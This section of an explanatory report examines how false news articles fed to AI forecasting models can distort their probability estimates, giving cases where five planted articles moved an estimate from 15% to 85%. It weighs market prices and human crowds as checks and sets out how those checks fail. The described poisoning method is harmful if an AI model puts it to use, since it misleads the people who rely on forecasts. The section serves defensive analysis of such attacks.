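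### Comparing the figure with a market or a crowd

When all five members have read the same false article, a warning has to come from outside the combination. Lu and Zhang recommend checking forecasts against market prices or human crowds. On their 500 questions, market prices had a Brier score of 0.074, far better than any of their three small-model forecasters. Some attacks would have stood out clearly against market prices. The market gave a 1% chance that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by the end of June, while five false articles raised one forecaster's estimate from 15% to 85%. The market also gave a 1% chance that the football club Nice would win the French league, while the forecaster's estimate rose from 25% to 85%.

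These forecasters were often far from the market price. Even without an attack, the forecaster in both examples gave an average probability of 49%, although only 15% of the questions resolved yes, so comparing its forecasts with prices would have raised many false alarms. Stronger models should stay closer to the market. But if the site corrects its figure whenever it differs from the price, the site adds little that traders don't already know.

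Attackers can move markets too. Zhang and Stadie cite a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon that sent its shares up 20% in 2015. Someone had filed the offer on the US securities regulator's public database. But holding a price at the wrong level usually costs money, while a false article costs almost nothing. A human crowd lacks this financial protection unless its members are paid for accuracy, and they may have read the same false article.

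Another problem is that traders watch the website's figure. If the attack raises the figure and they buy, the market price also rises and seems to confirm the forecast. The site could avoid this by comparing its new figure with the market price from just before it published the figure, or with forecasts from people who have not yet seen it. A price from before the false article appeared would also be unaffected by the article, but the new figure would differ from that price just as much after genuine news.
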